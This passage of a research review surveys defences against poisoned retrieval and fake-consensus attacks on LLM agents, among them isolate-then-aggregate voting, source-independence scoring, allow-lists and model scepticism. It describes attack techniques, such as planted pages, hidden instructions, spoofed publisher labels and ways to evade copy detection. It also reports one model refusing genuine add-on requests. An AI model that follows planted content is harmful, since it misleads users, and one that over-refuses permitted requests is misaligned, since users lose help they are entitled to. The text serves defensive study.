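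The value of an alarm also depends on how it is used. If 8% of alarms are correct, a platform's moderators would investigate about 12 topics for every campaign they found, and a large company could pay for that work. An agent that silently deleted every suspicious group would discard honest evidence about 11 times out of 12.

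## The view that limiting each source's influence is the remedy

Some researchers want to combine sources so that no minority of them can decide the answer, however convincing its pages are. They think a defender then doesn't need to find the planted items, which stay in the set but have too little influence to matter.

### Means and medians

Suppose seven websites give the cost of replacing a laptop's battery as $80, $85, $90, $95, $100, $105 and $110. The mean and the median are both $95. If an attacker who controls the last site changes its figure to $10,000, the mean rises to about $1,508, while the median stays at $95. A larger false figure would raise the mean further.

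An attacker who controls three of the seven sites can move the median only within the range of the honest figures, but one who controls four can set it to any number. The poison share at which this becomes possible is called the breakdown point. It is 1/*n* for a mean of *n* values, which is close to zero for a large set, and one half for a median. No method that treats all sources alike can have a breakdown point above one half, because it cannot distinguish a planted majority from an honest one.

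### Answering from each passage alone

A median needs separate numbers, but an agent that puts ten pages into one context produces only one answer, and a planted page can change how the model reads the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a way round this, which they call isolate-then-aggregate, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their system, RobustRAG, retrieves a set of passages, usually ten, and has the model answer the question from each one in a separate call, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. The system then ignores any passage for which the model replied that it didn't know, and combines the remaining answers.

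For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. If an attacker gets one passage into the top ten, it pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage, but the other nine produce the same answers as before because the model reads each one alone. If six of them choose A and three choose B, the attacker can make the result six to four but can't change the winner. In general, the result is safe if the winner's lead among the remaining honest answers is larger than the number of planted passages. If there are three planted passages and the honest votes are five to two, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no guarantee.

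Voting doesn't work for free text, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each word at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. In the short-answer tests, if all ten passages produced an answer, a word was kept only if it appeared in at least two answers. The model then answers the question from the remaining words without seeing any passage. An attacker who controls one passage can't get a new word kept, but can repeat a word that appeared in only one honest answer, so that it is kept. To certify a question, a program tries every combination of words the attacker could cause to be kept and records the worst resulting answer. If there are more than 15 such words, the program doesn't certify the question.

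A second version works while the model is writing. At each step, it adds up the probabilities that the separate runs assign to each possible next word. No run can contribute more than 1 to any word, which caps the attacker's influence.

### What the certificate assumes

With one planted passage in ten and the small model Mistral-7B, RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, whatever the passage contained. For short answers about recent news, the guarantee was 38%, compared with 71% correct without an attack. Under a one-passage PoisonedRAG attack, it still answered 72% of the news questions correctly, and the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The guarantee is lower because it covers the worst passage anyone could write. Each test used only 100 questions.

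The certificate gives the attacker a lot. They may know the model, the defence and the exact question, and may put their passages at any rank. But it rests on some conditions that matter for the many-item attack:

- It limits the number of planted passages among those retrieved, and does nothing to keep that number down.
- Honest passages that actually help to answer the question must outnumber the planted ones. Off-topic passages don't count, and in a data void there may be no helpful ones. When five of the ten passages were planted, the guaranteed accuracy was zero.
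- Certifying a question requires its correct answer. The percentages therefore describe a set of test questions, and users get no certificate for their own.
- The basic proof assumes that the attacker adds passages and leaves the others unchanged. An attacker who edits a page that already ranks well can corrupt any passage instead of displacing the lowest-ranked one, a case that Xiang and colleagues analyse separately.

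The proof also assumes the system searches only once. In an agent, a planted page could steer later searches towards more planted pages, and a vote at the end would not undo that.

### The test on forecasts

Forecasts are numbers, so a system can take their median directly. Suppose it makes seven forecasts, each from a different article, and every honest article leads to a probability between 0.10 and 0.25. If three of the seven articles are planted and each leads to 0.95, the median still comes from an honest article and is at most 0.25. If four are planted, the median is 0.95.

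Lu and Zhang tried this on their basic forecasting system. It made one forecast from each article that passed the relevance filter, plus one without any article, and reported the median.

| Planted articles | Forecasts flipped, no defence | Forecasts flipped, median of separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 18% |
| 5 | 74% | 52% |

With the defence, a single article had almost no effect. The flip rate was 18%, barely above the 12% to 13% that occurs between two runs anyway, and the average forecast rose by 0.03, compared with 0.13 without the defence. Five articles still raised the average forecast by 0.13, down from 0.22.

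Lu and Zhang put the number of forecasts per question at about seven, which implies that the filter often kept fewer than its limit of ten articles. About four planted articles got through on average, just enough for a majority of seven. The attacker would therefore have had a majority on only some questions, which fits a flip rate of about half. The result matches the theory of the breakdown point well, but it also shows how easily an attacker can pass that point, since four more articles turned failure into success.

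The defence made forecasts more accurate when there was no attack, improving the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222 (lower is better). Lu and Zhang explain that reading articles separately removes the system's tendency to give higher probabilities when it has more articles. However, the same model scored 0.159 without reading any news. The defence recovered part of the accuracy that a weak forecaster had lost through retrieval, so a better forecaster might not gain anything.

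### Keeping the largest consistent set

RobustRAG loses detail when it reduces answers to keywords. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose documents, which the model then reads together. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The system then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, trying every possible set if there are 20 documents or fewer. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

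With a perfect contradiction checker, this would remove all the planted documents whenever they were in the minority. For a checker with a small error rate, Shen and colleagues prove only that if at most a fifth of the documents are planted, the chance that any of them gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof applies only to large enough sets, so the experiments are a better guide for ten documents.

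On questions about recent news, GPT-4o-mini answered 77% correctly with no defence and no attack. One attacked document in ten reduced this to 49% if it ranked first and 64% if it ranked last. With ReliabilityRAG, the model answered 76% correctly without an attack, 70% when the attacked document ranked first and 76% when it ranked last. ReliabilityRAG's advantage over RobustRAG was greatest in longer texts. A judge model scored GPT-4o-mini's biographies 81 out of 100 without a defence, 80 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG.

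Those attacks used hidden instructions, although Shen and colleagues found similar trends for planted falsehoods. Harmless-looking items may be harder for this method to filter out, because it can only remove a document whose answer contradicts others, and a document that recommends one more product doesn't contradict the rest.

Relying on rank is also risky. For sets of 50 documents, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs, favouring high-ranked documents, and look for consistency among the 20 answers. In one test with Mistral-7B, accuracy stayed at 72% when the attacked document ranked last but fell to 54% when it ranked first. The method suits cases where attackers struggle to reach the top of the results, but an attacker can avoid that difficulty by adding a comment to a forum thread that already ranks there.

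### Sampling small groups

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the extra model calls by combining texts before the model reads them. It retrieves eight texts, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and converts each group into numbers, as retrieval software does. It then picks the group whose numbers are closest to those of a majority of the other groups, and gives the model a weighted average of that group's numbers. With the small model Vicuna-7B, a PoisonedRAG attack on one set of search questions succeeded 33% of the time without a defence and 1% of the time with PRA-RAG. Accuracy under attack rose from 35% to 68%.

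The guarantee holds only if more than half of the groups are free of planted texts. With one planted text among the eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, or 25% of the texts, only 20 groups are clean and the guarantee no longer holds. Working with groups therefore loses much of the median's tolerance for planted texts.

Tan and colleagues certify a limit on the angle by which an attacker can turn the combined representation, which is also a weaker guarantee than a correct answer. In one test with Mistral-7B, the limit averaged about 70 degrees, and two representations at 90 degrees have nothing in common. The low attack success rates are therefore better evidence for the method than its certificate is.

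*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes another design, which protects the notes that an agent keeps between sessions. The agent finds the 20 most relevant notes and answers five times, each time from five of those notes drawn at random. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. One planted note has a 25% chance of being in each draw and a 10.4% chance of being in at least three of the five, which it needs to win a majority. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with at least 93% without a defence. The protection weakens quickly as planted notes are added, and the same formula limits the attack's success rate to 40% for two notes and 68% for three.

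Sharma also describes how a minority can win a vote. If three honest answers give a refund period as "30 days", "a month" and "thirty calendar days", while two poisoned answers both say "90 days", a program that counts identical answers will choose 90 days. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect and avoids it by voting on the judge's labels instead of the wording. But to recognise the correct answer, the judge must already have the information the agent is trying to find, which is realistic for a company's refund policy but much less so for an open research question.

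### Scoring sources by whether others bear them out

The methods so far limit how much one document can affect one answer. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a system that instead scores each source on many claims and drops the low-scoring sources before the model writes its summary. To score a source, the system drafts a summary from the other sources and splits it into single claims. This leave-one-out scoring prevents a source from choosing the claims on which it is judged. A model then records whether each source supports, contradicts or does not address each claim.

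A simple count of agreements would reward pages that say yes to everything. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare two sources on the same claim and subtract how often they agree when the claims are different:

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims

Two pages that contradict every claim agree just as often when compared on different claims as on the same claim, so they score 0. If half the claims are true and two careful sources always recognise which, they always agree on the same claim and agree half the time on different claims, so they score 0.5. A source's final score is its average over all claims and all other sources.

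Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, a source does at least as well by reporting honestly and carefully as by any other strategy, and better than by reporting without regard to the evidence. The proof assumes that the sources are independent and that the other sources are, on average, more right than wrong.

In the main test, each question had seven documents, five truthful and two supporting a false answer. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share of correct answers was 25% with an ordinary summary, 39% with a method that kept only claims with majority support, and 72% with the scoring rule. The test favoured the scoring rule because four of the truthful documents were rewrites of the same reference text and so agreed closely.

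A smaller test used real web pages for 43 questions. Accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but most of the gap in scores between poisoned and truthful pages came from pages with added instructions to the model, which averaged 0.021. Pages that only gave a false answer, the kind that resembles harmless-looking poison, scored 0.047, hardly less than the truthful pages, which scored 0.049 to 0.065.

### What a colluding majority does to the scores

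Jiang and colleagues tested collusion using a bloc of four sources that contradicted every claim, alongside a few honest sources and one that promoted a false answer. When sources were scored by majority, the bloc scored above 0.9, the honest sources scored below zero, and only 9.5% of the final answers were correct. Under the new rule, the bloc scored almost exactly 0, the honest sources scored about 0.03, and 74% of the answers were correct.

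The subtraction was designed to catch this kind of collusion, but it fails against a majority that tells one consistent false story. Suppose five of seven sources support every false claim and deny every true one, the other two are honest, and half the claims are true. Each pair of liars scores 0.5, as does the pair of honest sources, and each pair of one liar and one honest source scores −0.5. A liar's average over the six other sources is then 0.17, while an honest source's is −0.33, so the system would drop the honest sources and summarize the lies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption about the other sources no longer holds.

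An attacker might not need a majority. According to Jiang and colleagues' analysis, a source that misreports a fraction φ of the claims keeps a share 1 − 2φ of the honest score, so a page that is false on one claim in ten would keep 80%. Truthful pages averaged about 0.107 on the Google questions, so such a page would score about 0.086, above the cutoff of 0.06. The guarantee against dishonest reporting covers only sources that misreport more than some minimum share of claims. Many harmless-looking items fall below any such minimum because they consist mostly of accurate background.

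### What the remedy costs

Generating separate answers takes more computing. Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as without the defence. The increase is less than tenfold for ten passages because each call is short. ReliabilityRAG adds 45 comparisons for ten documents. Leave-one-out scoring used about 174,000 input tokens per question for seven sources and cost about seven cents. That is affordable for an occasional important question, but an agent that reads hundreds of pages and draws many intermediate conclusions would incur that cost repeatedly.

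Some questions can only be answered by combining pages. If one article names a company's founder and another gives that person's birthplace, an agent that reads them separately can't tell from either one where the company's founder was born. A planted article that states a false birthplace outright would then supply the only answer. Shah and Ozgur's fictional worlds had this structure, so reading each source separately might have made their attack more effective.

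Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts. Tan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on questions that require combining two articles. Without an attack, the defence raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 55% to 57% but lowered Vicuna-7B's from 55% to 44%. Vicuna-7B lost even more on ordinary questions, so the need to combine articles doesn't explain its drop. With Tan and colleagues' own method, an attack lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on two-article questions from 49% to 37% but didn't lower it on ordinary questions.

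The hardest drawback to avoid is that a correct source can be discarded when most others disagree with it. If a manufacturer announces a battery recall this morning and nine older reviews call the battery safe, a vote among the ten pages discards the announcement because it is outnumbered, just as it would discard a single planted page. Jiang and colleagues concede that their rule provides no basis for preferring one source over ten that say the opposite. A correct source may be discarded even when it agrees with the majority. In their main test, a short but correct document scored an average of 0.039 on the Google questions, below the cutoff of 0.06, apparently because it said too little for other documents to confirm.

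Jiang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation, so that one reliable source can outweigh many unknown pages that disagree with it. The system would then need to know who published each page. An ordinary vote requires this too, because its breakdown point is measured in pages, and one publisher can pose as many publishers.

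## The view that only independent sources should count

Some researchers argue that agreement should count only when it comes from independent sources, because otherwise a publisher gets a vote for every page it publishes. Suppose an agent reads ten pages, six by one attacker and four by separate honest publishers. The attacker wins six to four if the agent counts pages, but loses four to one if it counts publishers. The researchers add that a long list of web addresses does not show that the sources are independent, and that further searching may not help because it often returns the same pages. To count only independent sources, the agent would need to know who published each page and how much the publishers' errors overlap.

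### How many sources ten pages are worth

Suppose *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, with errors of the same typical size. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two sources, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every source makes the same error. Averaging cancels only the errors that the sources don't share, so the average is only as accurate as one taken over a smaller number of independent sources:

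effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation of errors | Worth of 10 sources | Worth of 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
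| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the same reasoning to information sources in general and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* describes an experiment on what happens when a system ignores the correlation. A small Claude model read somewhat inaccurate memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. A program then combined the estimates into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time when the program treated 32 estimates from the same memo as independent. For a second program, which allowed for the shared memo, the figure stayed between 85% and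 94%. When 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, the figure was 93% for both programs.

The model also tended to misread a memo the same way each time. Putting the measured errors into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.81, so all 32 readings of one memo provided only as much information as about 1.2 independent reports.

### Juries whose members make the same mistakes

The same correction applies to votes. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, provided they decide independently and are each right more than half the time. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the result for correlated voters by replacing the number of voters with the effective number. If each source is right 60% of the time, a majority of ten independent sources is right about 74% of the time,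 and a majority of 100 about 98%. With a correlation of 0.5, both figures fall to about 61%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine language models from seven companies. The models judged how one sentence related to another on 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, while independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time.

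Using models from different companies is therefore a weak safeguard. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten models, so together they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent models. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Both studies measured models reading the same items, and the errors of different websites could be more or less correlated than those of the models.

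The formula also works poorly when someone has deliberately arranged the errors. In Levy and colleagues' example of ten secretly coordinated sources, the correlation between any two is only about 0.26, so by the formula the ten are equivalent to three independent sources. The jury approximation then gives the majority a 64% chance of being right, but the majority is right only 33% of the time. Even an agent that estimated ρ from the sources' past errors would be far too confident in the majority.

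### Tracing claims to their origins

An agent can't tell from text alone whether two sources are independent. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and two sources that are each right 70% of the time both support it. The claim has a 70% chance of being true if the second source copied the first, and an 84% chance if they are independent. The agent sees the same words in both cases, so whatever probability it gives will be at least seven percentage points off in one of them.

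Similar wording can be a sign of copying, but it can also mislead. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* describes a test of a program that grouped reports by similarity to estimate the number of sources behind them. Changing only the style of the reports changed the average estimate by 1.4 groups, while quadrupling the real number of sources changed it by 0.04. The styles were deliberately artificial, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary text.

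A more direct approach is to trace each claim to its origin. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a check in which a judge model looks for the "evidence root" of each cited source, the place its support ultimately comes from. An answer passes only if its sources have at least two different roots. An independent analysis with its own verification adds a root, but a mere mention that several outlets have reported something does not.

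This check should catch the citation chains in Chen and colleagues' product experiment, because the review and the forum post both rely on the same page. It would probably miss their synthetic consensus attack, because the three pages don't cite one another and so seem to have separate origins. An attacker could therefore evade the check by leaving out the citations, though the attack without them was less successful.

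Shared origins are easier to trace in medicine, because clinical trials have registration records that can link several papers to one trial. But *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models gave too much weight to several papers from one trial even when they could tell that the papers shared an origin. This is a reason to have a program discount such papers instead of leaving that to the model.

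Agents can also lose track of where information came from when they summarize pages for one another. Hu and colleagues suggest that each summary record which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. Later agents could then distinguish a repeated interpretation from a second piece of evidence.

### Finding copies by their shared mistakes

Database researchers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. Websites copy facts from one another without saying so, and a copied error can appear on more sites than the correct value. In a 2009 paper, *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed a way to infer copying from the facts alone. For example, a laptop has one true weight but many possible false ones, so two careful sites will often agree on the true weight but will seldom give the same wrong one unless one copied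 the other or both copied a third.

The method turns this into likelihood ratios. In the table, the chance that a site gets a fact wrong on its own is ε = 0.2, the number of possible wrong values is *m* = 10, and the chance that a copier copies any given fact is *c* = 0.8.

| What two sites give for one fact | Likelihood ratio for copying | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 1 + *c*ε/(1 − ε) | 1.2 |
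| The same false value | 1 − *c* + *cm*/ε | 40.2 |
| Different values | 1 − *c* | 0.2 |

Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that one of two sites copies from the other. If they agree on six claims, all true, the chance rises to 25%. If one of the six is false, it rises to 92% instead.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with five databases that list the employers of five researchers. Two of the databases copied from a third, with a few changes, and a simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Discounting the two copiers corrects two of the errors, and giving more weight to the more accurate databases corrects the last. The method still gives a copier some weight, because the copier may have checked or added some facts itself. With *c* = 0.8, a source that copies from one other keeps a fifth of a vote, so an original and two copies count as 1.4 votes instead of three.

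This method is much less effective against freshly written false stories. A language model can write five articles about a company from scratch, with accurate background and no copied errors. The articles share one falsehood, the attacker's claim, but it counts as a shared error only if the defender already knows it is false. Dong and colleagues' program starts without this information, so it alternates between estimating which facts are true and estimating who copied whom. If the planted articles outnumber the honest ones, the program may initially treat the claim as true. In the example above, the chance of copying then falls from 92% back to 25%.

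An attacker can also vary unimportant details. One disagreement between the two sites lowers the 92% figure to 69%, and a second lowers it to 31%. A new site with a single article also offers few facts to compare. Careless attackers may still leave traces. For example, the small model that wrote Lu and Zhang's articles gave a team's results for a season that had not yet begun. A better model would make fewer such mistakes.

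### One party under many names

If a page's content can't show who is behind it, the agent needs another way to check identity. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why this is hard. The paper concerns networks that keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers in case some are faulty or hostile. The copies give no protection if one party secretly runs all the computers.

A network without a trusted authority can require each newcomer to prove its resources, for instance by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. Douceur showed that an attacker with ten times the resources of an ordinary member can still pass as ten members. Unless the network tests everyone at the same moment, the attacker can also reuse one computer to pass as any number of members. The alternative is to have existing members vouch for new ones, but if three must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker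 with three accepted identities can admit any number of others. Links between websites are a form of vouching and have the same weakness.

A median tolerates planted pages as long as they are in the minority, but one attacker who publishes under ten names can match ten honest publishers. In this example, the breakdown point is still half of the pages, but only one in 11 publishers, or 9%.

Central oversight of domain names doesn't fully supply the missing authority, because one person can register hundreds of them. Douceur accepts that such systems can thwart some attacks, and a domain name is hard to forge and can stay with its owner for years. But an agent that counts sources needs to know whether two identities belong to different parties. Douceur observed that earlier research on electronic identity dealt mostly with preventing forgery and making identities last, and much less with this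 question.

### Publisher labels and allow-lists

Lu and Zhang's forecasting system responded almost equally to obscure and well-known publishers. Its forecasts rose by 0.215 with wire-service labels, 0.212 with obscure ones and 0.214 with common ones. They conclude that any rule about sources has to operate outside the model.

They tested one such rule, an allow-list that kept only the 2,000 most frequent of about 10,600 publishers.

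| Defence | Publisher given for the planted articles | Average shift | Forecasts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 0.21 to 0.22 | 74% |
| Allow-list | Obscure site | −0.004 | 14% |
| Allow-list | Allowed outlet, named falsely | 0.213 | 77% |

The list completely stopped articles from unknown publishers from having an effect, since the share of forecasts that flipped was similar to the share that flips without any attack. It did not make forecasts on genuine news less accurate. But the publisher's name was only text attached to each article, and changing it restored the full effect.

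This result applies mainly to collections and news feeds that pass on source names without checking them. An agent that fetches a page itself over a secure connection can confirm which domain the page came from. An attacker would then have to imitate a trusted domain, break into one, or find one that accepts contributions.

### What a signature can establish

Lu and Zhang call for provenance that nobody can forge, such as signed feeds or verified domains. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If a trusted outlet signed its articles, a false label or an altered text would fail the check, so the allow-list could work as intended. The agent could also count all of a publisher's pages as one source and track how often that publisher had been right.

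A signature can't show that an article is true, and *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* explains that it also can't show that two signed articles are independent. One person may hold several keys, and ten real newspapers may all have relied on the same wire story. Even sources with no recorded connection may share an error, for example if two surveys drew on the same unrepresentative group. Giving independent sources more weight would also give publishers a reason to hide their connections. But secrecy can be legitimate, as when a journalist wants to prove that two informants are different people without naming either. The paper suggests that cryptography might allow this but leaves the method to future work.

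Signatures help least with user-generated pages. A signature from Reddit would confirm that the page came from Reddit, but it would also cover any comment an attacker had planted in the thread.

The agent must also decide how to count pages whose connections are unknown. A cautious rule is to count them all as one source. Ten anonymous complaints about a laptop battery would then raise the probability of a fault from 10% to 14%, instead of to 86.5%. This stops an attacker who wrote all ten, but if ten real customers complained, the agent would overlook a fault that was very likely there.

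Even perfect information about where reports come from helps only if a model requires more than one source before accepting a claim. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, the cheaper model, Gemini Flash, accepted 93% of the false claims about invented people after a single report. Counting three copies as one source would usually still leave enough to mislead that model.

### Blocking pages that anyone can edit

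An agent could ignore sites that publish comments instead of working out who wrote each comment. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the research agent Co-STORM, removing eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from its search results for all 176 questions. This shuts out any text planted there.

The measured declines in report quality and source diversity were small. A model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and their average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 after the change. A measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Co-STORM did not search for more pages to replace the missing ones, so it worked from 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5.

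Zhang and colleagues doubt that these scores capture what the reports lost. The quality score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, so a fluent report can score well without including any first-hand experience. The diversity measure partly misses how a personal account differs from an official page. Their doubt is reasonable, because they chose topics on which people value advice from other users, and a score that hardly changes when all such advice is removed may not measure its value. But they report no measurement that shows a larger loss, so their conclusion that blocking makes reports worse is based more on argument than on data.

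The test covered only Co-STORM. OmniThink retrieves fewer pages and takes a larger share of them from these platforms, so it might lose more. A fixed list of platforms also misses smaller forums, and ordinary sites that an attacker has broken into.

### Who an allow-list leaves out

An allow-list goes further than blocking a few platforms, because it excludes every unapproved publisher. Critics object that this shuts out new, local and dissenting sources. A list based on how often publishers appear will exclude new and local sources however accurate they are, because a site that opened last week or a small-town newspaper has published little. Dissenting sources are excluded if they are small, or if whoever draws up the list mistakes disagreement for unreliability.

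There is little evidence on how much this matters. Lu and Zhang's allow-list left accuracy on genuine news almost unchanged, with a Brier score of 0.248 instead of 0.250 (lower is better). But their questions came from forecasting platforms, where questions tend to be about events that large outlets cover. The result is weak evidence for a question about a local water supply, where the only good source might be a residents' group.

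Another objection to an allow-list is that the well-known publishers it selects may depend heavily on one another. If 20 large outlets rely on the same agencies and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent sources is 1.9. For five unconnected outlets with a correlation of 0.1, it is 3.6. A list that keeps the 20 and drops the five excludes unfamiliar publishers but leaves the agent with less independent evidence.

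A gentler option is to give known publishers more weight without excluding the rest. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) offers some theoretical support by proving that a large group of independent voters will almost certainly reach the right answer if more competent voters get enough extra weight, even though every voter keeps a weight of at least one. Newcomers and dissenters would still have a say, but an attacker with 100 false identities would collect 100 minimum weights. The agent could prevent this by giving all unverified publishers one small weight to share, but then an honest newcomer's influence would shrink each time an attacker registered another site.

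## The view that a more sceptical model is the remedy

Detectors, medians and publisher lists all leave the model unchanged. Another view is that the weakness lies in how particular models read, and that it will shrink as models learn to judge evidence. People in Shah and Ozgur's test mostly found the truth even when a false article topped the results, which gives some reason for optimism.

### How far models differ

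The best evidence for this view comes from SearchGEO, the benchmark in which Chen and colleagues planted pages about invented products and services. All 13 models faced the same 264 attacked cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended an invented product, GPT-5.4-mini did so twice, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 83 times.

| Model | All attacks | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain | Searches per question |
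|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 2.7 |

Within each developer's range, the cheaper models did worse, and Chen and colleagues warn that users who pay less could be getting less safety without knowing it. But general ability doesn't explain all the differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended invented products about three times as often as GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model, which did so in 6.4% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash also resisted 18 of the 56 attacks that misled Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the Pro model wasn't simply a more careful version of Flash.

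The most resistant models also seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that some of the results might be coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched so little that Chen and colleagues think it relied on its existing knowledge. Searching more evidently does not protect a model by itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched more than any other model and still recommended an invented product in one case out of 11, while Gemini 3 Flash searched slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

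A model that knows the established password managers has little need to trust a page about an unfamiliar one, but its memory is of little use for a product released last month. If a model is instead suspicious whenever several pages praise an unfamiliar name, it may also reject a genuine new product. SearchGEO's main test could not detect such mistaken rejections because every product the attacker promoted was invented.

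### Too trusting or too suspicious

Chen and colleagues looked for both errors in a smaller test about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant. These add-ons, called "skills", let it handle tasks such as payroll, travel booking or trading. A bad recommendation is more dangerous here than in the main test, because the agent's answer may include a command that installs the attacker's software.

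The researchers gave two of the most resistant models ten such requests, first with real search results and then with three planted pages that recommended a made-up add-on.

| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine results: rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine results: gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planted pages: recommended the fabricated add-on | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

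The results under attack were similar in a test with six requests for each of three assistants' add-ons. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fabricated add-on in 17 of 18 cases, the newer and larger GPT-5.5 in 16, and Claude in none.

Claude refused to help in all ten cases, whether or not there was an attack, so its refusal had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave the user no evidence about whether the add-on was real. Attack success rates alone would still make it look perfect in this test. GPT-5.4-mini's willingness to help was equally uninformative, because each model in effect gave a single answer for the whole category.

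A test of scepticism has to report both the share of false claims a model accepts and the share of true claims it rejects. Making a model more suspicious lowers the first and raises the second. To lower both, the model has to be better at telling true claims from false ones. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in computer security, where Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

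Claude's false rejections may be a narrow problem. It made none in three requests about another assistant, Hermes Agent, or in eight about ordinary developer tools. When Chen and colleagues changed four of the OpenClaw requests so that the add-on would only read information, such as listing flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three of the four. Its rejections therefore depended partly on how much harm a mistake could do, which is sensible.

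GPT-5.4-mini's result is harder to explain if some models have simply learned to judge evidence. In the main test, it resisted all but two attacks. With OpenClaw add-ons, it accepted the fabrication in all 26 cases across every type of attack, including hidden text, which had never worked on it before. Its training data probably covered many established supplements and antivirus programs but few add-ons for a new assistant, so it had to rely on the pages.

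### Judging a source and acting on the judgement

A model may recognise a poor source and still repeat what it reads there. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for synthetic media literacy, found this in an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to Reddit, fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial rants. Every model could correctly identify which kinds of source were better.

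In the simplest task, each model received one unreliable document, such as a short story that mentioned an agency's budget, along with 15 irrelevant ones. It was told to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if it had no reliable one. Every model still gave the unreliable figure more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost every time.

The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. They could evidently use the difference in quality to choose between two answers, but they rarely used source quality to reject the only answer available. That would leave them vulnerable in a data void. All of them trusted Reddit more than the other unreliable sources, sometimes much more.

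Models that reason at length before answering did best, apparently because they could write down a judgement of each source and then act on it. Size helped less. The small reasoning model o3-mini outperformed GPT-4o, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was hardly better than the 4-billion-parameter version. The advantage of reasoning models somewhat supports the hope that better training will help, because developers have relied heavily on reasoning since then.

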